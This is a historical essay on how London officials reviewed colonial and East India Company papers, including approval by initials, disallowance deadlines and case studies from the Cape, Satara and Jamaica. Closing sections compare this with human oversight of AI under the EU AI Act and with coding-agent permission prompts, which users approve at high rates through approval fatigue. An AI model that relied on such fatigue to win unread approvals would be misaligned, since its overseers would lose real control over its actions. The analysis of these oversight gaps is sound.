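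Blackett also complained about Parliament's own ability to supervise the Company. The law required the Company to present its accounts within fourteen sitting days of 1 May, but a Treasury minister had told him that for many years this had been impossible. The President of the Board replied that this year's accounts had arrived on time. The papers were also very hard to use. One table set out the cost of the Company's home establishment in eight columns that nobody had added up, and the remaining costs were scattered over distant pages. Another gave salaries in two currencies without marking which was which. When Blackett read out figures for newly conquered provinces, a director sitting in the House called out that they were wrong, and Blackett retorted that they came from the Company's own statements. He suspected that the confusion was deliberate. Even if it was only careless, the Company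 had recorded a great deal in a form that was difficult to judge.

John Stuart Mill told a committee of the House of Lords on 21 and 22 June 1852 that the written record was the best thing about the system. The whole government of India was carried on in writing, he said, so the reasons for every act were on record, along with the arguments on both sides when officials disagreed. He said that people in London then gave these proceedings "a very rigid examination". They looked at the general principles and the spirit in which officials applied them, he added, but did not examine all the details.

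His example was the deposition of the Rajah of Sattara, an Indian prince. The British resident at Sattara reported on the case, and the governor of Bombay and each member of his council recorded an opinion. The decision then needed the consent of the governor-general's government. After that, the Court and the Board could together have reversed it, and any member could have raised it in Parliament.

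Mill also argued that the examination would be careful because the directors proposed replies but the Board had the final word. The directors' only real power was the strength of their reasons, which gave them a motive to study the papers and to employ able people to do it. A single minister with both powers could be as lazy as he liked. Mill said that the Board altered a draft "in principle and substance" less than once in a hundred times, which in his own branch would have meant less than one dispatch a year.

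A low rate of alteration could mean that the drafts were good, that the Board was not reading them, or that the Chairs had already trimmed them to suit the President. Mill himself said that the Chairs seldom sent up a draft when they knew the President disagreed with it. The Board made many small changes to Mill's drafts, so it probably read them, and Moir thinks Mill's estimate more likely right than not. Still, Mill admitted that the Board had sometimes approved a dispatch before receiving individual directors' written dissents, though he believed this had not happened on important matters.

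Several of Mill's other answers weaken the picture he was drawing. He said the Chairman gave no instructions on "a vast mass of ordinary business", and his staff did not think it necessary to ask for any. When one of the Lords asked how the Chairman could read all the papers himself, Mill replied that the official in charge gave the Chairman the substance, sometimes in a memorandum and sometimes in a proposed letter. Mill himself was therefore the Mr Mother-Country of East India House for relations with the Indian princes.

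On the second day he conceded that many subjects had once gone unreported. London had responded by requiring quarterly letters covering everything not reported separately. His claim that every act was on record depended on the governments in India obeying that rule, and the directors had no easy way of knowing if those governments left something out.

Mill also described an unexpected drawback of more thorough reading. Since 1834, when the Company gave up trade, all twenty-four directors had taken an active part in Indian business and raised more objections to the drafts. He thought this had perhaps made London less willing to lay down general principles, because it was harder to write one that a majority would accept. Yet he had just told the Lords that guidance for future cases was the most useful thing London had to offer.

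Mill was defending his employer, and in 1854 the directors raised his salary by £200, apparently in recognition of this work. He also knew one branch of the business far better than the rest. When the Lords asked about duties abolished on the north-western frontier in 1843, he said he was not familiar with the details of the revenue department. Blackett's transit duties were also revenue business, so each man may have been right about the part of the Company he described.

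Mill's emphasis also changed with the Company's needs. In 1852 he said that the directors had "virtually the largest share" in the home administration of India. Early in 1858, after the great rebellion, he drafted the Company's petition against its own abolition. In it he argued that the directors could not be the branch principally at fault, because the government's minister had the deciding voice. Both statements can be true, since the directors proposed nearly everything and the minister could change anything, and the petition did claim the directors' full share of responsibility. But the reformers had complained that nobody could tell whom to blame, and the Company's best advocate had now emphasized first the directors' power and then the minister's.

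Mill's private remarks are better evidence about the load, since he had no employer to please in them. In his 1837 letter to Thomas Carlyle, he said that work was arriving more slowly than he could do it, but he was writing during a quiet spell. He explained that his work came "in fits", and the following year he drafted more than twice as many dispatches. Earlier in 1837, with arrears to clear, he had felt like "a thorough mechanical drudge". Over the long run, though, the job seems to have been comfortable. In a passage of his *Autobiography* that he cut at his wife's request, he wrote that it took up fewer hours than almost any other business or profession and gave him nothing to be anxious about. This is convincing evidence about Mill's own workload, but weak evidence about that of the directors who had to judge what he wrote.

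Mill's and Blackett's accounts of the directors before 1834 are unexpectedly similar. Mill told the Lords that a committee of the nine most senior directors, including any who were past their best, had then handled almost all Indian business. They were "extremely overladen with business", he said, and examined the papers much more cursorily than their successors did. The contrast flattered the Company of 1852, but Mill had spent ten years drafting dispatches under the old arrangement, so his criticism also applied to the review of his own early work. The directors condemned the transit duties in 1825 but left them in place for the rest of this period. An overloaded committee might well agree with a complaint without ever ordering a change, although Blackett blamed the Company's bureaucracy and did not mention its workload.

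## What the office files show in particular cases

Mill and Stephen described how London was supposed to examine a dispatch, but the files are better evidence of what officials did with one. Minutes usually show who made the first recommendation, whether a superior objected, and who added only his initials. Corrected drafts show which words officials struck out. Witnesses forget these details, and a minister who signs a letter has no reason to mention that a clerk decided its contents.

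A small file from 1865, *Helps to Under-Secretary of State*, shows how little writing a decision could need. On 18 August Arthur Helps, clerk of the Privy Council, sent the Colonial Office a formal order about a Vancouver Island law. In minutes dated 22 August, Arthur Blackwood, the senior clerk, recommended sending the order on to the governor, and T. F. Elliot, the assistant under-secretary, wrote "Transmit". The draft reply, dated the next day, is in the name of Edward Cardwell, the secretary of state. Neither Cardwell nor Sir Frederic Rogers, the permanent under-secretary, left a minute. The matter hardly needed their attention, but anyone who saw only the finished letter would suppose that Cardwell had decided it.

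### Initials and precedent

Phillip Buckner, the historian who wrote the Dictionary of Canadian Biography essay on the office, defends approval by initials as an efficient use of precedent that left time for the hard cases. That defence depends on how the office handled the hard cases, and his account of the minutes is less reassuring on this point. When a dispatch raised a general question of policy, Stephen's minute usually set out the alternatives and nudged the minister towards the one Stephen preferred. The parliamentary under-secretary rarely challenged the advice and even more rarely won. Stephen also decided what information the minister should have, and clerks were reluctant to point out his mistakes.

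Several sets of initials on a paper therefore did not mean that several people had checked it independently. If Stephen had misread an enclosure, the people best placed to notice were a clerk, who would probably have kept quiet, and two politicians, who started from Stephen's minute. There were exceptions. According to *James Stephen on Gladstone, 1846*, Gladstone wrote extensive memoranda of his own during his few months in charge, and ministers had always handled politically sensitive subjects such as Canadian self-government themselves.

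Historians also disagree about whether Stephen's system worked well. R. B. Pugh, in an early and influential study, argued that his insistence on regular written minutes slowed the office down and brought it "some discredit". Buckner says a careful look at the records doesn't support this. The staff hardly grew while business increased rapidly, yet his overall impression is that the office was getting faster, and by the 1840s he had increasing difficulty finding examples of confusion. Both views could be partly right, since a rule that sends every paper past four desks could delay simple business and still keep officials from losing difficult business. Officials dated their minutes, so a historian could test Pugh's claim by measuring how long a sample of papers took to get through the office before and after 1836.

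J. W. Cell and D. J. Murray criticised the office instead for being badly equipped to form long-term policy. Buckner partly concedes this. He writes that the office became "the slave of a routine" and was best at current business, but he thinks its modern critics have misunderstood what it was for. Ministers assumed that the initiative in colonial government would come from the colonies, and they interfered in a colony's internal affairs only very reluctantly. In 1830 Sir George Murray, then secretary of state, said that abstaining from "any extraordinary activity" towards the colonies was a merit.

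Buckner's defence makes the office look more competent, but it does not show that the office judged what it approved. An official who believed that London should generally leave governors alone had a reason to write "approve" before he opened the enclosures. He would have had the same reason with only one dispatch a week, so such approvals are not evidence of overload either.

John Stuart Mill's approvals of political measures at India House came late, but they were not perfunctory. According to Moir, Mill was tougher on money and personnel, and would tell the governments in India to reverse decisions they had already made about officials' claims and the cost of the political establishments. Cell's criticism also fits Mill's branch less well. Robin Moore, a historian who studied Mill's drafts on the state of Oudh, found that for almost thirty years Mill preferred advice, pressure and temporary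 control to annexation, and accepted annexation only in the 1850s.

### Queen Adelaide Province, 1835–36

In December 1834 the Xhosa invaded the Cape Colony after years of losing land and cattle to it. The governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, drove them back. On 10 May 1835, without asking London first, he proclaimed the country between the Keiskamma and Kei rivers British and named it the Province of Queen Adelaide.

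Lord Glenelg, who had become secretary of state that April, replied on 26 December. He told D'Urban that the Xhosa had "ample justification" for going to war because of how the colonists had treated them, and that he should prepare to give up the province. Glenelg left him some room to send better reasons for keeping it. D'Urban objected and delayed, but had abandoned the province by the end of 1836. Andries Stockenström, a critic of the old frontier policy whom Glenelg had made lieutenant-governor of the eastern districts, then signed treaties with the Xhosa chiefs. Glenelg dismissed D'Urban in 1837.

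D'Urban had already fought a war and proclaimed a boundary by the time London considered the case, but Glenelg still examined it and overruled him rather than approving it by default. The reversal took about a year and a half, mostly because of sea voyages and D'Urban's reluctance.

Glenelg could do this because he had sources other than D'Urban, who wrote slowly and seldom. John Philip, who ran the London Missionary Society's work at the Cape, was sending his own account to Thomas Fowell Buxton, the MP who had led the parliamentary campaign against slavery, and Buxton took up the matter with Glenelg. From the summer of 1835, a Commons committee under Buxton was also investigating how British settlers treated indigenous peoples. Philip was not neutral, since he had quarrelled with settlers and officials for years. But his letters gave Glenelg a second version of events, and he could see where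 D'Urban's reports did not answer it.

Stephen's reforms can't be credited with the decision, because he did not become permanent under-secretary and introduce his system of minutes until February 1836, two months after the dispatch. He may well have helped to shape the decision himself, since Glenelg relied on his advice.

The minister probably mattered more than the procedure. Buckner describes Glenelg as the only secretary of state of the period who took more than a passing interest in the welfare of non-European peoples when politics did not force him to. In December 1847 a later governor, Sir Harry Smith, annexed much the same territory again. By then the office had a complete system of minutes and a minister, Lord Grey, who knew a great deal about the colonies, but he let the annexation stand.

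### The education draft of 1836

In March 1835 Lord William Bentinck, the governor-general of India, decided that public money for education should go entirely to teaching English literature and science in English. Thomas Macaulay, the historian and politician, then a member of the government in Calcutta, had argued strongly for this. The government would stop paying stipends to professors and students of Arabic and Sanskrit, and would stop funding translations.

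Mill prepared a long reply attacking the policy, which Moir summarises. Mill warned that people would take the withdrawal of funds as a rejection of their culture and religion, and that it might cause disaffection. He was willing to pay for colleges that taught English to future government employees, but he thought it "chimerical" to expect men who wanted just enough English to get a job to spread European ideas through the whole country. He thought most people would meet those ideas only in their own languages. Indian scholars would have to adapt the necessary terms from Arabic and Sanskrit, write the textbooks and do much of the teaching, but Bentinck had just cut off their funding, which Mill wanted the government to restore.

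Zastoupil (1991), in *J. S. Mill and Indian Education*, says that Mill drew on the ideas of H. H. Wilson, a noted scholar of Indian learning and a sharp critic of Macaulay. The draft also had to satisfy the Chairs, J. R. Carnac and John Loch, before it could go to the Board of Control as a previous communication. Sir John Hobhouse, the President of the Board, then wrote comments in the margins, which are printed in Mill's *First draft of a Court of Directors' Public Department dispatch to India* (2000). In December he rejected the whole draft, and the directors never sent it.

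Hobhouse had also heard from Lord Auckland, Bentinck's successor as governor-general of India. *The Home Government and Bentinck's Educational Policy* (Ballhatchet, 1951) cites letters from Auckland to Carnac on 17 June 1836 and to Hobhouse three days later. Hobhouse mentioned the first in a letter to Carnac on 12 December. So Auckland's private views were part of the discussion in London, though it is hard to say how much weight Hobhouse gave them. He had utilitarian connections and may have needed little persuasion to support the new policy.

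Bentinck's policy escaped rebuke because of a dispute in London. Mill had written a detailed criticism of it, the Chairs had let the criticism go forward, and Hobhouse had read it closely enough to argue in the margins. The Company needed Hobhouse's approval to send a criticism to India, but Bentinck's policy needed nobody's approval in London to continue. Either side could therefore stop a rebuke, and a disagreement left the governor-general's decision in force, just as neglect by an overloaded office would have done. In Calcutta the two would have looked the same unless Carnac or Hobhouse explained the silence in a private letter.

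Auckland later changed the policy himself. The Sunday Posts' *Since Macaulay* (2018), a popular account, says that his minute of 24 November 1839 restored the lost funds to the Oriental colleges, but for general improvements rather than student stipends. He also set up scholarships that students could use at either kind of college. Mill got part of what he had wanted, but only after the government in India had decided on it. The directors sent their considered reply on 20 January 1841, nearly six years after Bentinck's resolution. They accepted Auckland's compromise and declined to commit to any single system.

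Historians are lucky to have Hobhouse's comments. Moir found that the records of the Board's informal scrutiny are very full for Mill's political and foreign drafts but mostly missing for the other departments, including the one this draft came from. Other proposed rebukes may have been dropped at the same stage without leaving a record, so a missing reply is poor evidence that nobody had read the letter from India.

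### The Raja of Satara, 1839

When Mill told the Lords about the careful stages of review in the Company's government, his example was the deposition of the Raja of Satara. Satara was a Maratha state that the British had re-established after the war of 1817–18. Its raja, Pratap Singh, held it under a treaty that restricted his dealings with other powers. From 1836 officials of the Bombay government collected evidence that he had tried to win over Indian soldiers in the Company's army and had conspired with the Portuguese at Goa. He denied it. In 1839 the new governor of Bombay offered to overlook the matter if the raja accepted certain conditions, but he refused because he thought accepting them would amount to a confession. In September the governor deposed him and put his brother on the throne.

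The governor was Carnac, who three years earlier had been the Company's Chairman and had sent Mill's education draft to Hobhouse. The directors were now judging a former colleague, and Hobhouse was still President of the Board. Some directors dissented. The raja's agents campaigned in London for years, the Company's shareholders debated the case repeatedly, and MPs raised it in the Commons. Very few acts of an Indian government got so much attention, but neither the directors nor the Board reversed this one.

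Volume clearly did not cause this result. The reviewers at each official stage agreed with the one before, and they all worked from the same evidence, most of which officers of the Bombay government had gathered in secret. The raja never had a proper trial at which he could question the witnesses. A director who read every page could judge whether the statements supported the conclusion, but had little chance of finding out whether a witness had lied or a letter was forged. Mill was right that many people examined the case, but their agreement protected the raja much less than it would have if even one of them had collected separate evidence.

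Timing also helped Carnac. When London came to consider the case, the raja's brother was already on the throne. London still had the formal power to restore the raja, but doing so would have meant deposing a second ruler and publicly admitting a serious injustice. A reviewer in this position might sincerely agree with the decision, or might doubt it but decide it was too late to act, and his approval would look the same in either case.

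The surviving papers don't show which of these was more common in London. Since Mill ran the political correspondence, he presumably drafted much of what the directors wrote about Satara. A historian can probably see whether Hobhouse changed the wording, but not what the Chairs, who knew Carnac well, told Mill before he began drafting.

### The Queen's Advice, 1865

By the start of 1865 Jamaica had suffered two years of drought. Edward Underhill, secretary of the Baptist Missionary Society, wrote to Cardwell on 5 January about the letters he was getting from missionaries on the island. Underhill's *Tragedy of Morant Bay* (1895) reprints his letter to Cardwell. He estimated that sugar and other commercial farming could employ at most 60,000 of an agricultural population of over 400,000. At least 130,000 adults therefore had to live on what they grew on their own small plots, and the drought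 had ruined their crops. He asked for an inquiry into the island's laws, taxes and economy since the end of slavery.

The Colonial Office followed its normal rule and sent the letter to the governor, Edward Eyre, for a report, so the man whose government Underhill was criticising would tell the office how seriously to take the criticism. The office already had some reason to be careful with Eyre's opinions of his critics. In October 1862 the Duke of Newcastle, Cardwell's predecessor, had reproved him for attacking the private characters of people who had attended a political meeting, and told him to concentrate on what they said and did.

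That spring some poor people in the parish of St Ann petitioned the Queen for land and for relief from their distress. Eyre forwarded the petition to London with his own comments. According to *The Queen's Letter of 1865 and British Policy towards Emancipation* (Knox, 2009), Henry Taylor drafted the reply, and Rogers and Cardwell approved it. Taylor, the author of *The Statesman*, had worked on West Indian business for about forty years.

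The reply, sent on 14 June in the Queen's name, told the petitioners that their prosperity depended on working for wages steadily and continuously, whenever the planters needed them. It advised them to rely on their own industry and prudence rather than on schemes that other people had suggested. Eyre had 50,000 copies printed and distributed around the island, where the reply became known as the Queen's Advice.

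The National Archives' catalogue gives 11,221 as the registration number of one of Eyre's dispatches, which reached London in mid-November 1865. If the numbers ran in a single series from January, the office was on course for about 12,700 papers that year, or roughly forty each working day. With so many papers to handle, the office might easily have marked a petition from a few poor people in one parish "put by". Instead, its most experienced official on West Indian affairs wrote an answer, and the two men at the top of the office approved it. Their approval could have been a formality, but Cardwell is unlikely to have let a message go out in the Queen's name without looking at it.

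Taylor's advice assumed that wage work was available to people who wanted it. Underhill had told Cardwell five months earlier that it was not. Underhill's figures were rough and unsourced, but an inquiry could have checked them. London relied on Eyre instead. As in 1835, the minister had both a missionary's account and a governor's. Glenelg had used the missionaries' account to question D'Urban, while Cardwell's office asked Eyre to assess Underhill's.

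The officials also seem to have agreed with Eyre before they read him. In 1862 Cardwell told Underhill that he had always taken a deep interest in emancipation but doubted whether the measures adopted had been the best ones for the former slaves. Knox treats the reply as part of British policy on emancipation and indentured labour going back to 1830. If so, Taylor was applying a precedent, which is how Buckner says a good office should save time. The precedent dealt with whether people were willing to work on the estates, but by 1865 the more urgent question may have been whether the estates had work to give them. A busier office might have made the same mistake, but here an experienced official made it while giving the petition his attention.

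On 11 October a crowd attacked the courthouse at Morant Bay, in the south-east of the island, and killed the parish's chief magistrate and others. Eyre declared martial law, and his forces killed more than 400 people. They also hanged George William Gordon, a member of the island's Assembly and one of Eyre's main opponents. Eyre sent his account on 20 October, and Cardwell's office published it in the *Supplement to The London Gazette* on 18 November. In his explanation, as summarised in The National Archives' catalogue, he blamed Baptist ministers, Underhill's followers and Gordon.

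Knox observes that modern historians treat the Queen's Advice as a major cause of the rising. This is hard to establish, because St Ann is on the other side of the island from Morant Bay, and the royal commission that investigated the rising also dealt with land disputes and distrust of the local magistrates. The Advice may have increased people's anger without being a main cause. The fault in the reply does not depend on what happened in October, because Cardwell already had the information that cast doubt on it in his hands in January.

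After the rising, the office was more careful with its drafts on Jamaica. On 12 June 1866 Rogers had the government's lawyers check part of a dispatch before it went to the governor. It concerned the Act of Indemnity, which protected Eyre and his officers from legal action. The lawyers replied two days later that the draft was right, and approved an amendment suggested in the margin. A year earlier, the office had answered the St Ann petition without any inquiry into its complaints.

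### How far the cases can be generalised

A shortage of reading time did not decide the outcome of any of these cases. But this is weak evidence against the overload claim, because historians studied these cases closely for the same reasons that ministers paid attention to them. They involved a war, a long public controversy over education, the fall of a prince, and a message from the Queen. An approval that nobody thought about is much less likely to leave an argument in the file or to attract a historian. The four cases therefore come from the part of the offices' work where overload would have done the least harm.

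They are better evidence about what careful reading could achieve. London overruled the governor only in the Cape case, where the minister had an independent account and was inclined to believe it. But independent information could also mislead. In 1846 Gladstone took the bishop of Tasmania's word that scandalous rumours about Governor Eardley Wilmot's private life were true. *James Stephen on Gladstone, 1846* describes how Gladstone told Wilmot he would never work in the colonial service again, despite Stephen's warning that such hearsay would not stand up in court. When Wilmot protested and Gladstone asked the bishop for support, the bishop denied any involvement. Gladstone had to back down, but Wilmot died in early 1847, before this could help him.

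The effect of a review that worked can also be hard to see. In a letter of 1866, which Moir quotes, Mill said that he had approved of every annexation by Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, except that of Karauli, a small Rajput state. London disallowed this one at once. But Dalhousie had given up the idea before he learned of London's decision, so the veto changed nothing in Karauli. It may have made him more cautious elsewhere, but a single case can't show that.

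A random sample would test ratification by default much better. A historian could draw, say, 300 numbers from the Colonial Office registers, read the enclosures of each paper, and look for serious problems that the minutes did not mention. If the sample contained none, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since the upper limit after no cases in *n* trials is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Even then, at the volume of 1866, as many as 123 papers a year could have contained a serious problem that nobody in London noticed.

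## Laws that gave effect to silence

London's silence is easier to interpret for colonial laws than for many other papers in the registers, because Parliament had often fixed its legal effect in advance. The Crown could annul a colonial law already in force, a power called disallowance, and several statutes limited the time it had to do so. Other provisions did the opposite and gave a measure no effect until London approved it.

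| Statute | What London reviewed | Time allowed | If London did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Regulations made in Bengal | Two years from their making | They stood |
| India Act, 1784 | The Company's draft replies | 14 days from receipt; two months from 1813 | The draft could not go out |
| Constitutional Act, 1791 | Canadian acts the governor had approved | Two years from receipt in London | They stood |
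| Constitutional Act, 1791 | Canadian bills the governor had reserved | Two years from reaching the governor | They failed |
| Government of India Act, 1833 | Laws made by the governor-general in council | No limit | They stood, but London could still object |
| British North America Act, 1867 | Acts of the new Canadian parliament | Two years from receipt in London | They stood |

### The two-year limit

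The Regulating Act was Parliament's first serious attempt to control the Company's government in Bengal. It let the governor-general and his council make regulations for Calcutta, which they had to register in a new Supreme Court there and copy to a secretary of state. The King could disallow a regulation, but if he did not do so within two years, it became fully valid. The two years began on the day the council made the regulation, so the voyage to England could use up several months of them.

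Parliament improved on this in 1791, when it divided Quebec into Upper and Lower Canada and gave each an elected assembly. The *Constitutional Act, 1791 (UK)*, on PrimaryDocuments.ca, let the governor assent to a bill passed by both houses of a province, refuse it, or reserve it for the King to decide. If he assented, the bill became law, and he had to send a copy to a secretary of state "by the first convenient Opportunity". The King could then disallow it by Order in Council, a formal order made with his Privy Council, "at any Time within two years" after the secretary of state received it. The secretary of state had to certify the day of receipt, and the two years ran from that day even if nobody read the copy.

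Disallowance took effect only when the governor announced it in the province, so it did not undo what people had already done under the act. A one-year tax law could therefore expire, with all the money collected, while officials in London still had a year left to object.

A reserved bill had no force unless the governor announced the King's assent within two years of receiving the bill from the assembly. The two years included both ocean crossings. If London neglected the papers, an act the governor had assented to stayed in force, while a bill he had reserved lapsed. The effect of neglect therefore depended on a choice the governor had already made in Quebec or York, within his instructions.

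Colonial acts on certain subjects, including religious worship, the clergy's income and the Crown's right to grant waste land, had to lie before both Houses of Parliament in London for thirty days before the King could assent, and either House could stop them. On these subjects, at least, Parliament was unwilling to rely on an official noticing a bad law in time.

The colonists kept the two-year rule when they designed their own federation. In October 1864 John A. Macdonald, later Canada's first prime minister, drafted a resolution making federal acts subject to disallowance within two years, "as in the case of Bills passed by the said Provinces hitherto". PrimaryDocuments.ca (2024) reproduces the draft, which also gave the governor-general one year to disallow a provincial act. Both rules went into the British North America Act of 1867. Section 56, still printed in Department of Justice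 Canada's *THE CONSTITUTION ACTS, 1867 to 1982*, lets the Queen in Council annul an act within two years of receiving it if she "thinks fit to disallow" it. Parliament extended the provisions to the provinces by substituting one set of officials and periods for another, which *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 2)* calls "a confused and muddled way" to express the intention.

For a decade governors-general continued to reserve some federal bills. *The Constitution of Canada*, a Victorian legal handbook, records that the custom ended in 1878 because the power to disallow acts within two years was considered sufficient for all purposes. From then on, federal measures normally took effect unless somebody in London acted against them. This was a reasonable way to save work if officials there read the acts that arrived, but it ended the arrangement under which a reserved bill went no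 further if they failed to read it.

Parliament dropped the time limit for India. Court Kutchehry's *Government Of India Act, 1833* reproduces the surviving sections of the statute that gave the governor-general and his council the power to make laws for all British India. Their laws had the same force as an act of Parliament "so long as they shall remain unrepealed", and no court had to register them. The directors, subject to the Board of Control, could at any time tell the governor-general to repeal a law. Their silence therefore never made a law final, though a law could stay in force for decades anyway.

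The 1833 Act did require the directors' consent in advance on two subjects. Without it, the governor-general could not let the Company's own courts sentence European-born British subjects to death, and could not abolish the courts the King had set up by charter.

### The Board's deadline

The Board of Control also had a time limit, and its response did much to hide what it was doing. The India Act of 1784 required it to return each of the Company's drafts within fourteen days. *The India Board (1784-1858)* (Foster, 1917) explains that this was far too short when several long drafts arrived together and the commissioners had other offices to run. At least three commissioners also had to sign a formal letter justifying any change.

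The Board and the Company got round the limit with the "previous communication", an informal draft that the Board's staff could examine at leisure because the legal period had not begun. When the official draft arrived, the staff already knew what was in it and could return it quickly. Parliament extended the period to two months in 1813, but the Board and the Company kept the informal stage until 1858 because they found it so convenient.

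As a result, the official record leaves out most of the Board's corrections. The Company's Secretary told the select committee of 1852 that the Board altered no more than 5% of official drafts. He also said that more than half of the previous communications came back unaltered, so the Board changed a large minority of them, although many of these changes affected little more than the wording. Most of the previous communications no longer exist, because the India Office apparently destroyed them when it moved in 1867.

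Missing this deadline would apparently not have approved the draft, because no dispatch on Indian government could leave without the Board's consent. The delay would have left the measure in force in India, as Hobhouse's rejection of Mill's education draft did in 1836.

Foster also reports that when the Board was new, Henry Dundas, who ran it, arranged for George III to receive copies of every draft, every alteration and all the directors' minutes as a further safeguard. The arrangement stopped after about two years, "the papers being found too voluminous". It is rare to find the amount of paper recorded as the reason a reviewer dropped out.

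The commissioners stopped holding formal meetings in 1816. After 1833 the law still required a second signature alongside the President's, and for important documents a junior clerk collected it, usually from the Lord Privy Seal, a minister with few duties of his own. A directors' signature could be even weaker evidence of approval. In 1816 and again in the 1830s the Court of King's Bench ordered the directors to sign dispatches that the Board had altered against their wishes, and they did.

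### Confirmed, disallowed or left to its operation

Once a governor had assented to an act and sent it home, the Crown could confirm it, disallow it or, in the official phrase, leave it "to its operation". Confirming an act gave up the right to disallow it later. Some acts needed confirmation because they contained a suspending clause, which kept them out of force until the Crown approved them. An act left to its operation stayed in force because the governor had assented to it. Where the law set a time limit, the Crown could still disallow such an act until the limit expired.

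Leaving an act to its operation was usually a recorded decision. But the act had the same legal force whether officials had read it and found it harmless, disliked it but thought a quarrel with the colony would be worse, or not read it. Only the last case is ratification by default, and a list of the acts in force does not show which acts were ratified that way.

For much of the period, James Stephen, the Colonial Office's legal adviser, was supposed to make sure that somebody had read the colonial acts. In 1824 Robert Wilmot-Horton, the parliamentary under-secretary, assured West Indian interests that Stephen reported only on whether an act was compatible with the laws of England, not on whether it was a good idea. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, this assurance was not quite honest. Stephen admitted that it was "something of a fiction" to treat his reports as mere legal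 opinions, since they dealt with every topic he thought deserved the secretary of state's notice.

The West Indian planters had reason to worry, because their assemblies made the laws governing enslaved people and Stephen had joined the office partly to help abolish slavery. His reports are probably the best evidence against the claim that London let colonial acts through unread, because he was a trained reader with strong opinions who was looking for things to object to.

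The work must have been heavy, though. If each of his forty or so colonies passed 10 to 30 acts a year, which is only a guess, he had 400 to 1,200 to read, or roughly two to five every working day. The office also consulted him on any legal or constitutional question. If ministers accepted his legal reports as readily as they later accepted his minutes, the check depended entirely on his reading.

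### What a low rate of disallowance shows

The Crown disallowed, or annulled, few colonial laws. Elmer Beecher Russell, in *The Review of American Colonial Legislation by the King in Council* (1915), found that the Crown disallowed 469 of the 8,563 acts that the mainland American colonies submitted, or 5.5%. After 1867 it disallowed only one act of the Canadian parliament. Canada's federal government was much readier to use its own power to disallow provincial acts within one year. Gérard La Forest, in *Disallowance and Reservation of Provincial Legislation* (1955), counted 112 such disallowances, the last in 1943.

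These figures could have come from careful reading or from almost none. Ottawa may have read provincial acts more closely than London read federal ones, but it also had more reason to object because it was competing with the provinces over railways and land.

London's single Canadian case at least shows that officials could act quickly. In May 1873, during a scandal over a railway contract, the Canadian parliament passed an act allowing its committees to question witnesses on oath. The British government's lawyers concluded that parliament had no power to pass it, and by early July the act was void. But politicians on both sides of the Atlantic were following the scandal, and Macdonald had expressed doubts about the act, so officials needed little vigilance to spot the problem.

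The handbook *The Constitution of Canada* supports a less alarming explanation for the low rate of disallowance. It advises that a governor-general ought to satisfy himself, before assenting, that a bill is within the parliament's powers, and notes that he usually had legal advice on the point. A governor who did this would stop bad bills before they reached London as acts. Reservation could also stop a bill before it became an act. Canadian historians generally count 21 federal bills that governors-general reserved between 1867 and 1878, of which six never received assent. A count of disallowed acts, which includes only one for those years, omits these six refusals. It also omits bills that colonial politicians dropped because they expected a refusal, and acts that they amended after a private warning from London.

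London's review let through some South Australian acts that later turned out to be defective. From the late 1850s Benjamin Boothby, a judge of the colony's Supreme Court, held one local act after another to be invalid, including acts that people had relied on for years. He was difficult and many of his rulings were wrong, but the British government's lawyers found that he was right about some of them. Parliament had to validate the colony's legislation with two statutes, in 1863 and 1865. The second, the Colonial Laws Validity Act, also narrowed the grounds on which a judge could strike down a colonial law.

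The defects were mostly technical. For example, some acts altering the colony's constitution had not gone through the special procedure the law required. An official might have noticed this and thought it harmless, but a check on the legality of colonial acts should have caught this kind of mistake. Governors and legal advisers probably stopped most of the seriously bad laws, but London still let some invalid ones stand. No one could have learned either fact from a disallowance rate near zero.

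### Human review in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known modern legal rule on human review of AI systems. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in regulated machinery. An AI agent falls under the article only if somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose, so an agent that writes software usually does not.

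Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

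These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for examining a decision, no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no general staffing level. It requires oversight proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. An employer could assign one well-trained person to oversee a system that ranks 2,000 applicants a day. Because the Act gives no figure, a regulator who objected would have to argue that this oversight was not effective. In most cases the overseer's power resembles disallowance, because the system's output can take effect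 unless a person steps in.

The article specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. As with a reserved bill, silence stops the action. The rule also resembles the second signature at the Board of Control, but it is stricter because it requires two separate checks. However, a log with two names would look the same if the second person had simply agreed with the first.

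## Records of people reviewing AI agents at work

The AI Act leaves most coding agents unregulated, so companies and individual programmers decide how closely to watch them. The best records come from software development, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools log who approved what. Many of the figures come from companies that sell agents, so the figures call for the same caution as Mill's evidence to the Lords.

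### What a person is asked to review

Claude Code is a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types a task in ordinary English, such as repairing a broken login page, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. People can check its work at several stages.

| What the person reviews | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | Before it runs | The agent waits |
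| A plan | Before the work starts | The agent waits |
| Finished code | Before it joins the shared program | It waits, unless the team's rules let it through |
| Logs | Afterwards | The action stands |

A permission prompt is a request to run a single command. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual setting asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A plan is a written outline of the steps the agent will take. Finished code usually reaches colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change that they can comment on before somebody merges it into the main version. Logs, or transcripts, record what the agent did, and people mostly read them when something looks wrong.

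If nobody answers a permission prompt, the agent stops, much as a bill reserved for the King failed if London did nothing. But a busy user can still approve a command without reading it, or give a standing permission so that the prompt never appears.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many similar requests.

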